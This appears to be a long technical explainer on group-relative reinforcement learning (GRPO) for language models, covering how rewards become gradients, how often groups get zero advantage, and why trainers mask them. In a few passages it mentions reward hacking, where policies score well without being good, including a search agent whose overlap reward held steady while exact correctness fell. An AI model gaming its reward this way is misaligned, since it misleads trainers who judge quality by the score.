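# Which responses update the model in group-relative reinforcement learning, and what to do with those that have zero advantage

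## How group-relative training turns rewards into updates

Group-relative reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training large language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes several answers to the same problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used again to train the reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes it as the most common choice for training open reasoning models.

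The algorithm judges each reward relative to the others in its group, so when all the responses in a group earn the same reward, they all have zero advantage. Generating them still takes computing time. Researchers disagree about whether to drop these groups, replace them, avoid generating them or find another use for them, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly how a reward changes the model's weights.

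### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model (the "policy") produces an output and receives a numerical reward, and its weights are adjusted to make high-reward outputs likelier. For chat assistants, the reward usually came from a reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, named in *Tulu 3* (2024), replaces the reward model with a checking function. A response earns a fixed positive reward if the function verifies it, and zero otherwise. For mathematics, the function can compare the final answer with a reference answer, and for code it can run tests. DeepSeek preferred rules because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, neural reward models invite reward hacking in long training runs, meaning that the policy finds outputs that score well without being good.

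A response, or rollout, is one complete answer that the model samples for a prompt during training. The model samples G responses to each prompt, and these form a group. The success rate p is the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly. The fraction of correct answers in the group is an estimate of p.

### From a reward to a gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The logarithm of a whole response's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens. Its derivative with respect to the model's weights is a vector, the score vector s, which points in the direction that makes this particular response more likely. Policy-gradient methods add up such vectors, each with its own multiplier:

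update = average over responses of A × s

The update raises the response's probability when A is positive, lowers it when A is negative, and leaves it unchanged when A is zero. If A is the reward r, the average of r × s over many samples equals the gradient of the expected reward, because the derivative of a probability π is π times the derivative of log π. Computing this gradient doesn't require differentiating through the checker, so the checker can be any program.

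Raw rewards make a noisy estimate, though. On a problem that the model always solves, every sampled answer earns 1 and every one gets a push upwards. Those pushes cancel only on average, over many samples. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, some guess at the reward to expect on this prompt. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a baseline that does not depend on the response reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient. The proof takes one line, with the sum running over all possible responses y:

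average of b × s = b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, so the derivative of their sum is zero. A response's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, and it determines how strongly and in which direction training pushes that response's probability.

### Why GRPO dropped the value function

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, called the value function or critic, which predicts at each step how much reward is still to come. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games.

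*DeepSeekMath* identifies two drawbacks of using a critic to train language models. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a great deal of memory and computation. The reward also usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that in long reasoning, a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote first, so a partial answer is poor evidence of the final reward.

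GRPO samples a group of responses to each question and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 per question to train R1-Zero, whose score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The argument for using a group average instead of a critic is that it needs fewer computing resources and is easier to tune, not that it is a better baseline. DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH used a 16-billion-parameter model and varied λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic's intermediate predictions. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, a common default, but came close to it at λ = 1.0.

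Replacing the critic with a group average changes the advantages on easy and hard prompts. If a critic predicts 0.9 on an easy problem, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.1, even if all the sampled answers are correct. The group average in that case is exactly 1, so each advantage is zero.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the response, contrary to the condition in the proof above. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this is harmless, because subtracting the group mean from a reward gives the same result as subtracting the mean reward of the other responses and multiplying by (G − 1)/G. For G = 8 the factor is 0.875, which a slightly larger learning rate makes up for.

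### The objective, part by part

GRPO takes one further step and divides by the group's standard deviation. With rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

and every token of the response receives this same number. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over prompts:

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ { min[ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ] − β Dᵢₜ }

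Here i indexes the responses in the group, t indexes the tokens of response i, and Lᵢ is that response's length in tokens.

The probability ratio ρᵢₜ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated it. It starts at 1. Generation is slow, so trainers often sample a large batch and then make several updates from it. After the first update, the model no longer matches the one that generated the responses, and the ratio corrects for this mismatch.

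Clipping limits that correction. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a token loses its gradient only once its probability has moved far enough in the wanted direction. Schulman and colleagues tested the objective with and without clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result. Clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39 because it ended far below random on one task.

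The KL penalty β Dᵢₜ discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually a copy from before the training. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) GRPO estimates it for each token as

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. The weight β was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Many later systems for reasoning switch the penalty off. One is *DAPO* (2025), a variant of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University whose developers argue that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway.

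Some trainers add an entropy bonus, which Schulman and colleagues included as an option in PPO. The bonus favors spreading probability over many tokens, so that the model continues to explore. The original GRPO objective has no such term. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are auxiliary terms. Neither depends on the advantage, so both can change the weights even when every advantage is zero. The reward gradient is the part of the update that comes from the advantages.

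GRPO as written averages the loss first over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so every response has equal weight and a token in a long response counts for less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with two responses that have equal advantages, one of 4 tokens and one of 7. Each token of the short response gets a gradient of 0.25, and each token of the long one gets 0.14. *DAPO* found that averaging by response punished long, repetitive gibberish too weakly, so it instead sums over all tokens and divides by their total number, which makes every token count the same. The divisor, whether a count of responses or of tokens, is called the loss normaliser. A response with zero advantage adds nothing to the reward part of the sum but still counts in the normaliser unless it is removed.

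### Two groups of eight

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, so the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero because deviations from a mean always do.

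If all eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 1, and both the deviations from it and the standard deviation are 0. The advantage is then 0/0, but software usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage 0. The term inside the minimum is therefore zero whatever the probability ratio, and the group contributes no reward gradient. The same happens if all eight are wrong. A group is unanimous if all its responses earn the same reward, and mixed otherwise.

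| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

*DAPO* uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages because it doubles both the deviations and the standard deviation. Adding a second component to the reward can change the advantages. R1-Zero was rewarded for putting its reasoning inside the prescribed tags as well as for the right answer, so eight wrong answers could still form a mixed group if only some were badly formatted. The update from such a group would be based only on formatting.

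Nor does the *whole* update vanish if the KL penalty is on. *DeepSeekMath* gives the multiplier on each token's score vector, for the case of a single update per batch, as

A + β (π_ref/π − 1)

When A is zero, as in a unanimous group, only the second part of the multiplier remains. With β = 0.04, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets a multiplier of 0.04 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.02, which pulls it weakly back towards the reference. This pull is very small compared with an advantage of 1.73.

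### The group-standard-deviation identity

For right-or-wrong rewards the arithmetic of the example condenses into a formula, which Bay and Yearick call the group-standard-deviation identity. Let k of the G responses be correct, with at least one right and one wrong. The mean reward is k/G, and the standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

A correct response has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ = (G − k)/(Gσ). A wrong one has −k/(Gσ). Write s̄₊ for the mean score vector of the correct responses and s̄₋ for that of the wrong ones, so that the correct score vectors sum to k s̄₊ and the wrong ones to (G − k) s̄₋. Averaging advantage times score vector over the group gives

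g = (1/G) [ k × (G − k)/(Gσ) × s̄₊ − (G − k) × k/(Gσ) × s̄₋ ]

The two terms share a factor:

g = k(G − k)/(G²σ) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

But k(G − k)/G² is σ², so one σ cancels, and

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = (√(k(G − k))/G) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

The update moves the model away from the average wrong answer and toward the average right one. It is scaled by σ, the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.433 when two of eight answers are correct, peaks at 0.5 when half are correct, and is zero when all or none are. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, scales the update by σ² instead.

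The result is exact for any group size and any number of weights if rewards are binary, the KL penalty is absent or counted separately, and the update is the first one after sampling, when all probability ratios equal 1 and no clipping occurs. Dividing each response's contribution by its length, as GRPO does, replaces s̄₊ and s̄₋ with length-averaged score vectors but leaves the algebra otherwise unchanged. Pooling the group's tokens only divides the result by the average length.

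σ measures how strongly a *consistent* difference between right and wrong answers enters the update. Bay and Yearick read it as the size of the update, but the length of g is σ times the length of s̄₊ − s̄₋, which also depends on k because an average over one or two responses is noisier than an average over four. In the extreme case where the score vectors of right and wrong answers differ only by random scatter, with variance v, the squared length of s̄₊ − s̄₋ is on average v/k + v/(G − k), or vG/(k(G − k)). Multiplying by σ² cancels k and leaves v/G, so a group with one correct answer would move the weights just as far as an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick checked their formulas in a simulation of 6,000 prompts, but it could not show this distinction because each prompt had a single adjustable parameter, for which s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1. The distinction doesn't matter for unanimous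 groups, since zero advantages give a zero reward gradient however long the score vectors are.

### Where else the reward gradient goes missing

When all G responses in a group receive the same reward, none of their tokens has a reward gradient on any pass over the batch. This case wastes the most computation, because generating all G responses yields no comparison. Individual responses and tokens can lose their reward gradient in other ways, including in groups with mixed rewards.

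If rewards can take more than two values, a response's reward can equal its group's mean even when the rewards in the group differ. For example, in a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the response that scored 0.5 has zero advantage. With right-or-wrong rewards, a response has zero advantage only when every response in its group got the same reward.

Clipping applies to each token separately. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it sets the gradient to zero when the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1 + ε, or when the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1 − ε. Neither can happen on the first update after sampling, because the model has not yet changed. DeepSeek made only one update per round of sampling in *DeepSeekMath*, so clipping never occurred. For *DeepSeek-R1*, it generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 mini-batches,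 so from the second mini-batch onwards the model had changed and clipping could occur. The *DAPO* recipe also makes 16 updates per round.

The upper clipping limit restricts rare tokens most. At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient stops, whereas the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which no probability can reach. *DAPO* raised the upper limit on the ratio to 1.28 for this reason. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, and warned that a low value cuts off the gradient for a significant number of tokens while a high one risks instability. Taken literally, that setting allows ratios from −9 to 11. Since a ratio of two probabilities is never negative, tokens with negative advantages are never clipped. CISPO clips the ratio but keeps it as a fixed weight on the token's gradient, so clipping never removes a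 token from the update. GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole response, so its clipping removes entire responses.

Trainers also exclude some tokens from the loss on purpose. They always mask the prompt, since the model did not write it, and some also mask answers cut off at the length limit. By default, a truncated answer receives a punitive reward, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. When *DAPO* left truncated answers out of the loss, training became more stable, and its 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 30 to 36. A truncated answer in a group with mixed rewards has a non-zero advantage, but these trainers mask it because its reward is unreliable. When every response in a group receives the same reward, the advantages are zero even if the rewards are reliable.

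## How often every response in a group gets zero advantage

With right-or-wrong rewards, the chance that a group turns out unanimous depends on two numbers: the group size G and the model's success rate p on the prompt. The model samples each response independently, so all G are correct with probability p^G and all G are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Only one of these can happen at a time, so the probabilities add:

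P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.7 or 0.3 | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.95 or 0.05 | 81.5% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 19.4% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 or 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 72.5% | 52.6% |

If a model solves a problem nine times out of ten and samples eight responses per visit, all eight will be correct on 43% of visits, and those visits provide no reward gradient. The next visit may well produce a mixed group, so unanimity is a property of a particular group of responses rather than of the prompt. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), a study of difficulty labels in training data, counted how often each of 156 prompts contributed to training at G = 8. Every prompt produced a mixed group at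 least once in five runs.

### From one prompt to a whole dataset

The average success rate over a dataset is a poor predictor of the share of unanimous groups. If a dataset has two prompts, one with p = 0.05 and one with p = 0.95, the average is 0.5. At G = 8, the formula gives a 0.8% chance of a unanimous group for p = 0.5, but each of these prompts produces one 66% of the time.

The gap arises because the function is convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere. Its second derivative, G(G − 1)[p^(G−2) + (1 − p)^(G−2)], is always positive. The function's average value is therefore never below its value at the average success rate, so the average success rate gives only a minimum for the expected share of unanimous groups. If the average is 0.95, at least 66% of groups of eight are expected to be unanimous. If it is 0.5, the expected share could be anywhere from 0.8% to 100%.

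Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, had already answered each problem 64 times. They put each problem's observed success rate into the formula and averaged the results. As a check, they drew smaller groups from the 64 recorded responses.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
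|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, by the formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
| Unanimous, drawn from the recorded responses | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | – |

Increasing the group size helps less and less, because the prompts that remain unanimous are the ones closest to p = 0 or p = 1. The model failed all 64 times on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded all 64 times on 7.2%. Some of these problems might have mixed results in a larger group, since a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 wrong answers in a row. Bay and Yearick conclude that all 11.2% would be unanimous at any group size, but this treats an observed rate of 0 or 1 as the true rate.

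The 64 recorded responses to each problem form a group of 64, so the measured share at G = 64 is 11.2%, and the formula's estimate of 17% is too high. Chance spreads the observed success rates more widely than the true ones, and because the formula is convex, this extra spread again raises the average.

For some problems, the responses are all right or all wrong even in far larger samples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 MATH problems that a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, answered correctly in all 512 attempts or in none.

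### How large a group each prompt needs

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Knapsack RL*, worked out how many responses the model needs on average to produce a mixed group. If the first response is right, which happens with probability p, the model needs another 1/(1 − p) on average to get one wrong. If the first is wrong, it needs another 1/p to get one right. Altogether that makes

1 + p/(1 − p) + (1 − p)/p = 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1

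If each response has probability p = 0.5 of being correct, it takes 3 responses on average to get both a correct and an incorrect one. At p = 0.01 it takes about 100 on average, and a group needs about 229 responses to have a 90% chance of containing both.

Bay and Yearick set a stricter standard. In a very large group, the standard deviation σ that scales the update in their identity settles at √(p(1 − p)). In a small group σ is lower on average, partly because some groups are unanimous and have σ = 0. Their group-size law says how large G must be for the average σ to come within a fraction ε of its limit:

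G ≥ 1 / (8ε p(1 − p))

The law comes from a second-order Taylor approximation. The fraction correct, k/G, has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/G. Multiplying half of that variance by the second derivative of √(p(1 − p)), which is −¼(p(1 − p))^(−3/2), gives the average shortfall in σ. As a fraction of the limit, the shortfall is 1/(8Gp(1 − p)).

At p = 0.5, the law predicts that 10 responses are needed to reach 95% of the limiting σ, while the exact number is 11. At p = 0.05, it predicts 53, but the exact number is 69. The law underestimates the number needed when p is near 0 or 1 because it doesn't fully account for unanimous groups. With the usual eight responses, a prompt at p = 0.05 reaches only 54% of the limiting σ.

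At p = 0.05, the model needs about 20 responses on average to produce at least one right and one wrong, but 69 before the average σ is close to its large-group value. The law covers σ but not the noise in the average score vectors, so it doesn't determine which group size improves the model most for a given amount of computation.

### What training runs have recorded

The Big-Math figures describe a model that isn't learning. To see how the share of unanimous groups changes during training, Bay and Yearick ran their simulation of 6,000 prompts for 150 steps, with groups of eight and starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. The share rose towards 100% as the simulated policy mastered its prompts, and it matched the formula almost perfectly (R² = 0.999). This was expected because the simulation drew right and wrong answers independently, as the formula assumes. Each prompt also had its own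 parameter, so progress on one couldn't help with another.

Training on one prompt can raise a language model's success rate on others, because all prompts share the same weights. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 17,000 problems released with *DAPO*, using 256 prompts per iteration and eight responses per prompt. In the first 70 iterations, about one pass through the data, the share of all-wrong groups, recorded separately from all-correct ones, peaked near 95%. At that peak, at most 13 of the 256 prompts had a reward gradient. The model still improved quickly. It had seen each problem only about once, so the few mixed groups had evidently raised its success rate on other problems too.

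Between iterations 70 and 600, roughly 40% to 60% of groups were mixed. The all-correct share then climbed to 40%, while the all-wrong share stayed around 20%. By iteration 1,000, only about 20% of responses contributed to the reward gradient. Li and colleagues counted contributing responses, but the share of mixed groups is the same because every group had eight responses and rewards were binary. The late shares of all-correct, all-wrong and mixed groups add up to 80%, so they can't all describe the same iteration.

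*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 9,922 of 16,882 training steps (58.8%) produced zero-variance groups in a standard GRPO run on MATH with G = 8. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. Those steps used more than 46 million tokens, or about 4,600 per step. Each step probably contained one group, since that would put the average response at about 580 tokens, a plausible length for a MATH solution.

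A share of steps generally can't be treated as a share of groups. If each step contains eight independent groups, about 96% of groups must be unanimous for every group in a step to be unanimous 70% of the time. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a share of steps for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition problems with eight responses each. On about 70% of steps, every response was wrong, and both reward and loss were exactly zero. On the other steps, the reward averaged 0.48. An average that high would be unlikely if those steps had also contained many all-wrong groups, so each step probably covered very few prompts.

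Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) plotted the proportion of zero advantages during training in *AAPO* and found that it came close to 100% more often in the later steps. A step with few prompts can easily reach 100% by chance, so the rising frequency of these peaks is better evidence that zero advantages became more common than any single peak is.

*Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports the lowest share of unanimous groups, about 5%, in training a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parameters for each token) with hundreds of billions of parameters. The model's developers had already taken several measures to reduce this share, so it isn't comparable with figures from ordinary GRPO runs.

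### All wrong or all correct

In the run by Li and colleagues, all-wrong groups dominated at the start and all-correct groups at the end, and *DAPO* reports a similar rise in all-correct prompts. The order depends on how hard the problems are for the model at the time. Llama-3.1-8B had more all-correct than all-wrong problems on Big-Math before any group-relative training, while Verma's 32-billion-parameter model kept getting problems that it couldn't solve.

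The difference matters because an all-wrong group may come from a problem on which the model can still improve a lot, while an all-correct group usually comes from one on which it has little left to gain. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the all-wrong share at successive checkpoints while comparing two versions of GRPO. Relative performance was lower when the share was higher (correlation −0.86). This doesn't show that all-wrong groups held the model back, since a model that performs worse will also get every response wrong on more problems.

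Missing gradients don't explain every case of slow learning. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, prompts classed as unlearnable contributed to only 2.14 steps in an average run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. Yet the model improved slowly on 35 of the 156 prompts even though they had mixed groups and contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt.

### What moves the share

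With right-or-wrong rewards, the share of unanimous groups depends only on the success rate p and the group size G. Any other factor can therefore change that share only by moving success rates towards or away from 0 and 1.

Problems far beyond the model's ability start near p = 0, and problems it has already mastered start near p = 1. For prompts in between, increasing the group size makes unanimous groups less common. In *Each Prompt Matters*, sampling more responses per prompt reduced the rate of unanimous groups by 17%. However, doubling G also doubles the compute needed for generation, and the Big-Math figures show that it helps little when p is near 0 or 1.

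Training widens the gap between success rates on different problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with a trillion-parameter model, tracked the chance of solving a problem in one attempt and the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Both rose at first. Later the 1,024-attempt rate levelled off while the one-attempt rate kept rising, so the model was becoming more reliable on problems it could already solve but not learning to solve many new ones. Success rates on the solvable problems then approach 1 while the rest stay near 0, and the responses in groups at both ends become all correct or all wrong.

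This is how a loss of diversity increases the share of groups with zero advantage, but only if the responses vary less in correctness. Eight entirely different solutions that all reach the right answer still get zero advantage. If a model favors a wrong answer and training or sampling narrows its choices, its success rate may fall to zero.

Sampling temperature has a similar effect. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors likely tokens. At 1, the sampler uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while at 0.5 it squares them and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a response is a single choice between a right answer with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84. The chance that all eight responses in a group are right or all are wrong rises from 5.8% to 26%. Real responses involve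 thousands of choices, and raising the temperature too far can introduce errors into every response in a group, so a higher temperature doesn't always produce more mixed groups.

A small prompt set can lead to groups with zero advantage because the model soon sees the same prompts many times. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to try to make VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, refuse harmful requests. The model learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts, each of which came up about 80 times over 300 steps with eight prompts per step. During training, the model also received an instruction to refuse harmful requests, so all eight responses to a prompt were likely to be clean refusals with the same top reward. Latif and colleagues suggest that the reward gradient vanished because the responses within each group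 came to receive identical rewards.

They didn't report the share of zero-advantage groups, so this remains a hypothesis, which their results only partly support. In exploratory runs, the rate of unsafe responses was 21.3% with 30 prompts and 15.2% with 1,000, with some ups and downs in between. But if unanimous groups had only stopped the model from learning, the model trained on 30 prompts should have stayed near the original model's rate of 15.4% instead of getting worse. Latif and colleagues note that the few prompts with mixed groups would dominate the update, which could explain some of the increase. The runs may also have differed in random seed and computing budget.

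### Partial credit

Graded rewards make ties less likely. If a response earns reward value v with probability q_v, the chance of a unanimous group is the sum of q_v^G over all values. If the model never fully solves a problem but gets halfway in 30% of its attempts, every group is unanimous under right-or-wrong rewards. Giving half credit for getting halfway lowers that chance to 0.7⁸ + 0.3⁸, or 5.8%, at G = 8.

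Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on mathematics problems in *SCOPE-RL*. When the model got fewer than half of its eight responses to a problem right, they gave it the problem again with a series of preparatory sub-questions. Each correct sub-answer earned partial credit if all the earlier ones were also correct. The share of groups with differing rewards stayed higher than under plain GRPO. But the method generates a second group for every such problem, and the sub-questions also make the problem easier, so partial credit may not account for the whole difference.

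Partial credit also lets the model earn reward without getting the right answer. Verma trained a search agent with a reward based on the overlap between its answer and the reference answer. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. A group with mixed rewards always produces a reward gradient, but the gradient is useful only to the extent that the differences in reward reflect differences in quality. Partial credit can also still leave a group with zero advantage, because under the grades that Latif and colleagues used, all eight responses can earn the top grade.

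### Logging the share

Neither the average reward nor the loss shows how many groups are unanimous. An average reward of 0.5 could come from evenly split groups or from equal numbers of all-correct and all-wrong ones. The loss can keep changing because of a KL penalty even when every advantage is zero. Verma therefore recommends recording, from the first step, the share of groups that are all correct and the share that are all wrong, along with the mean and standard deviation of the reward.

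Two of Verma's runs show why. In the first, the task was too hard for the model, so no group contained a correct response and the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The second, the 32-billion-parameter run, looked much the same on most of its steps, and Verma nearly stopped it. But the remaining steps had mixed groups, and the model was learning from them.

Verma also uses the share to interpret a reward curve that has flattened. If most groups are unanimous, the reward no longer provides a signal and needs changing. If groups still vary and the average is near a sensible ceiling, the model has learned what it can and training should stop. This rule can mislead when rewards are right-or-wrong, because a high average makes most groups unanimous. In one of Verma's runs, a 4-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 95% on the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word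 problems. If it also averaged 95% on the training prompts, at least 66% of groups of eight would be unanimous because the model had mastered most of the material.

Separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups show what to change. If most are all-correct, the model has learned most of what it can from its prompts and needs harder ones. If most are all-wrong, it needs easier problems, larger groups or a reliable form of partial credit.

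## The case for masking zero-advantage responses

Masking leaves unanimous groups out of the loss without replacing them, so the model trains on a smaller batch. This avoids computing gradients for those responses but can't recover the compute already used to generate them. Masking seems at first to have no other effect, because the reward part of a unanimous group's loss is zero, as *ExTra* (2026) also proves.

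The case for masking zero-advantage responses is that they still affect the update, even though their policy-gradient term is zero. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus apply to every response in the batch, and every response counts towards the loss normaliser.

### Auxiliary terms on unanimous groups

In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that the KL and entropy losses gain relative weight when unanimous groups add nothing to the policy loss, which could make training less stable. They therefore trained their reasoning models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, only on groups in which at least one response had a non-zero advantage. This filter keeps or drops whole groups, so a zero-advantage response in a mixed group stays in the batch.

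The size of the effect follows from simple arithmetic. Let u be the share of unanimous groups in a batch, ḡ the average reward gradient of the mixed groups, and ā the average auxiliary gradient of all groups. Adding up the gradients and dividing by the number of groups gives

update = (1 − u) ḡ + ā

If the trainer masks the unanimous groups and divides by the number of groups that remain, the update is ḡ + ā, provided that the auxiliary gradients are similar across groups. Without the mask, if 75% of groups are unanimous, the update contains a quarter of the reward gradient ḡ and all of the auxiliary gradient ā, so the auxiliary terms weigh four times as much relative to reward as with the mask. In general, they weigh 1/(1 − u) times as much, where u is the fraction of unanimous groups.

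| Unanimous groups | Reward gradient without the mask | Relative weight of auxiliary terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 44% | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 20 |

Bay and Yearick calculated the 44% share for Big-Math at G = 8, and the 95% is close to the peak share of all-wrong groups in the *Knapsack RL* run.

"Alike" here means alike in both direction and size. If the auxiliary gradients of different groups had unrelated directions, they would partly cancel. Averaging over four times as many groups would then halve the auxiliary gradient and reduce the reward gradient to a quarter, so the auxiliary gradient's relative weight would double instead of quadrupling.

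*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) trained language-model agents on multi-turn tasks, sorted the training prompts into six equal buckets by how much rewards varied within each prompt's group of responses, and measured the gradients from each bucket. The reward gradient grew steadily with reward variance, while the combined KL and entropy gradient was about the same size in every bucket.

Wang and colleagues use this result to explain what they call template collapse, in which an agent's reasoning looks varied on any one prompt but hardly depends on what the prompt is. They argue that regularisation acts the same way on every prompt and gradually erases the differences in reasoning between prompts. The measurement doesn't establish this, because gradients of equal length can point in different directions. The KL penalty pulls the model towards what the reference model would write for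 that particular prompt, and the reference model may distinguish between prompts very well. To prevent collapse, they train only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, which improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. This filter can also drop mixed groups with low variance, so the gains don't show what masking only unanimous groups would achieve.

A fourfold increase matters only if the auxiliary terms were already large enough. With β = 0.04, the KL multiplier for a token that has doubled in probability goes from −0.02 to −0.08, which is still small beside an advantage of +1.73. With β = 0.001, it would be −0.002 after the increase. Comparing multipliers understates the auxiliary terms somewhat, because the reward gradient is a difference between right and wrong answers, so whatever they have in common cancels, while KL gradients in a shared direction add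 up. Even so, the auxiliary terms are likely to dominate only if their coefficients are large, nearly all groups are unanimous, or the model has moved far from its reference.

The KL penalty has no gradient at the start of training, when the model and its reference are identical, but an entropy bonus acts from the first step. He and colleagues found the bonus's effect highly sensitive to both the coefficient and the training data. If the share of unanimous groups rises from 50% to 80%, the bonus's weight relative to reward rises from two to five times its nominal value, even with the same coefficient.

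Their own recipe is less exposed to this problem than the argument suggests. It has no KL penalty, because they found that the penalty held back performance late in training. It also adjusts the entropy coefficient automatically to keep entropy from falling below a target, which could offset some of the extra weight.

### The loss normaliser

The normaliser affects the update even without auxiliary terms. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the reward gradient as a sum over mixed groups divided by the size of the whole batch, which produces the factor 1 − u. The French company Mistral removed the KL penalty when training its first reasoning model but still dropped zero-advantage groups, because they lead to "smaller gradients with increased noise sensitivity" (*Magistral*, 2025).

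How much the reward gradient shrinks depends on what the trainer divides by. If it divides by the number of tokens in the batch, longer responses add more to the divisor. Suppose 75% of groups are unanimous and their responses are twice as long as those in mixed groups, perhaps because the model writes more on problems it can't solve. Mixed groups then supply only a seventh of the tokens, and the reward gradient shrinks to a seventh instead of a quarter.

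Mistral's recipe also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of all advantages in the mini-batch. Including the zeros from unanimous groups would lower that standard deviation. If zeros made up 75% of the mini-batch, the standard deviation would halve and the advantages in the mixed groups would double, so the reward gradient would shrink to a half instead of a quarter.

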